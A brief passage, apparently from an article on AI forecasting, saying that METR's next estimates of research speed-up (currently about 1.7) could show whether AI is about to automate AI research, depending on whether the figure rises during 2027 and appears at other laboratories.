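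METR's next estimates could help decide between the two forecasts. If AI is about to take over research, the speed-up should rise well above 1.7 during 2027 and also appear at other laboratories.
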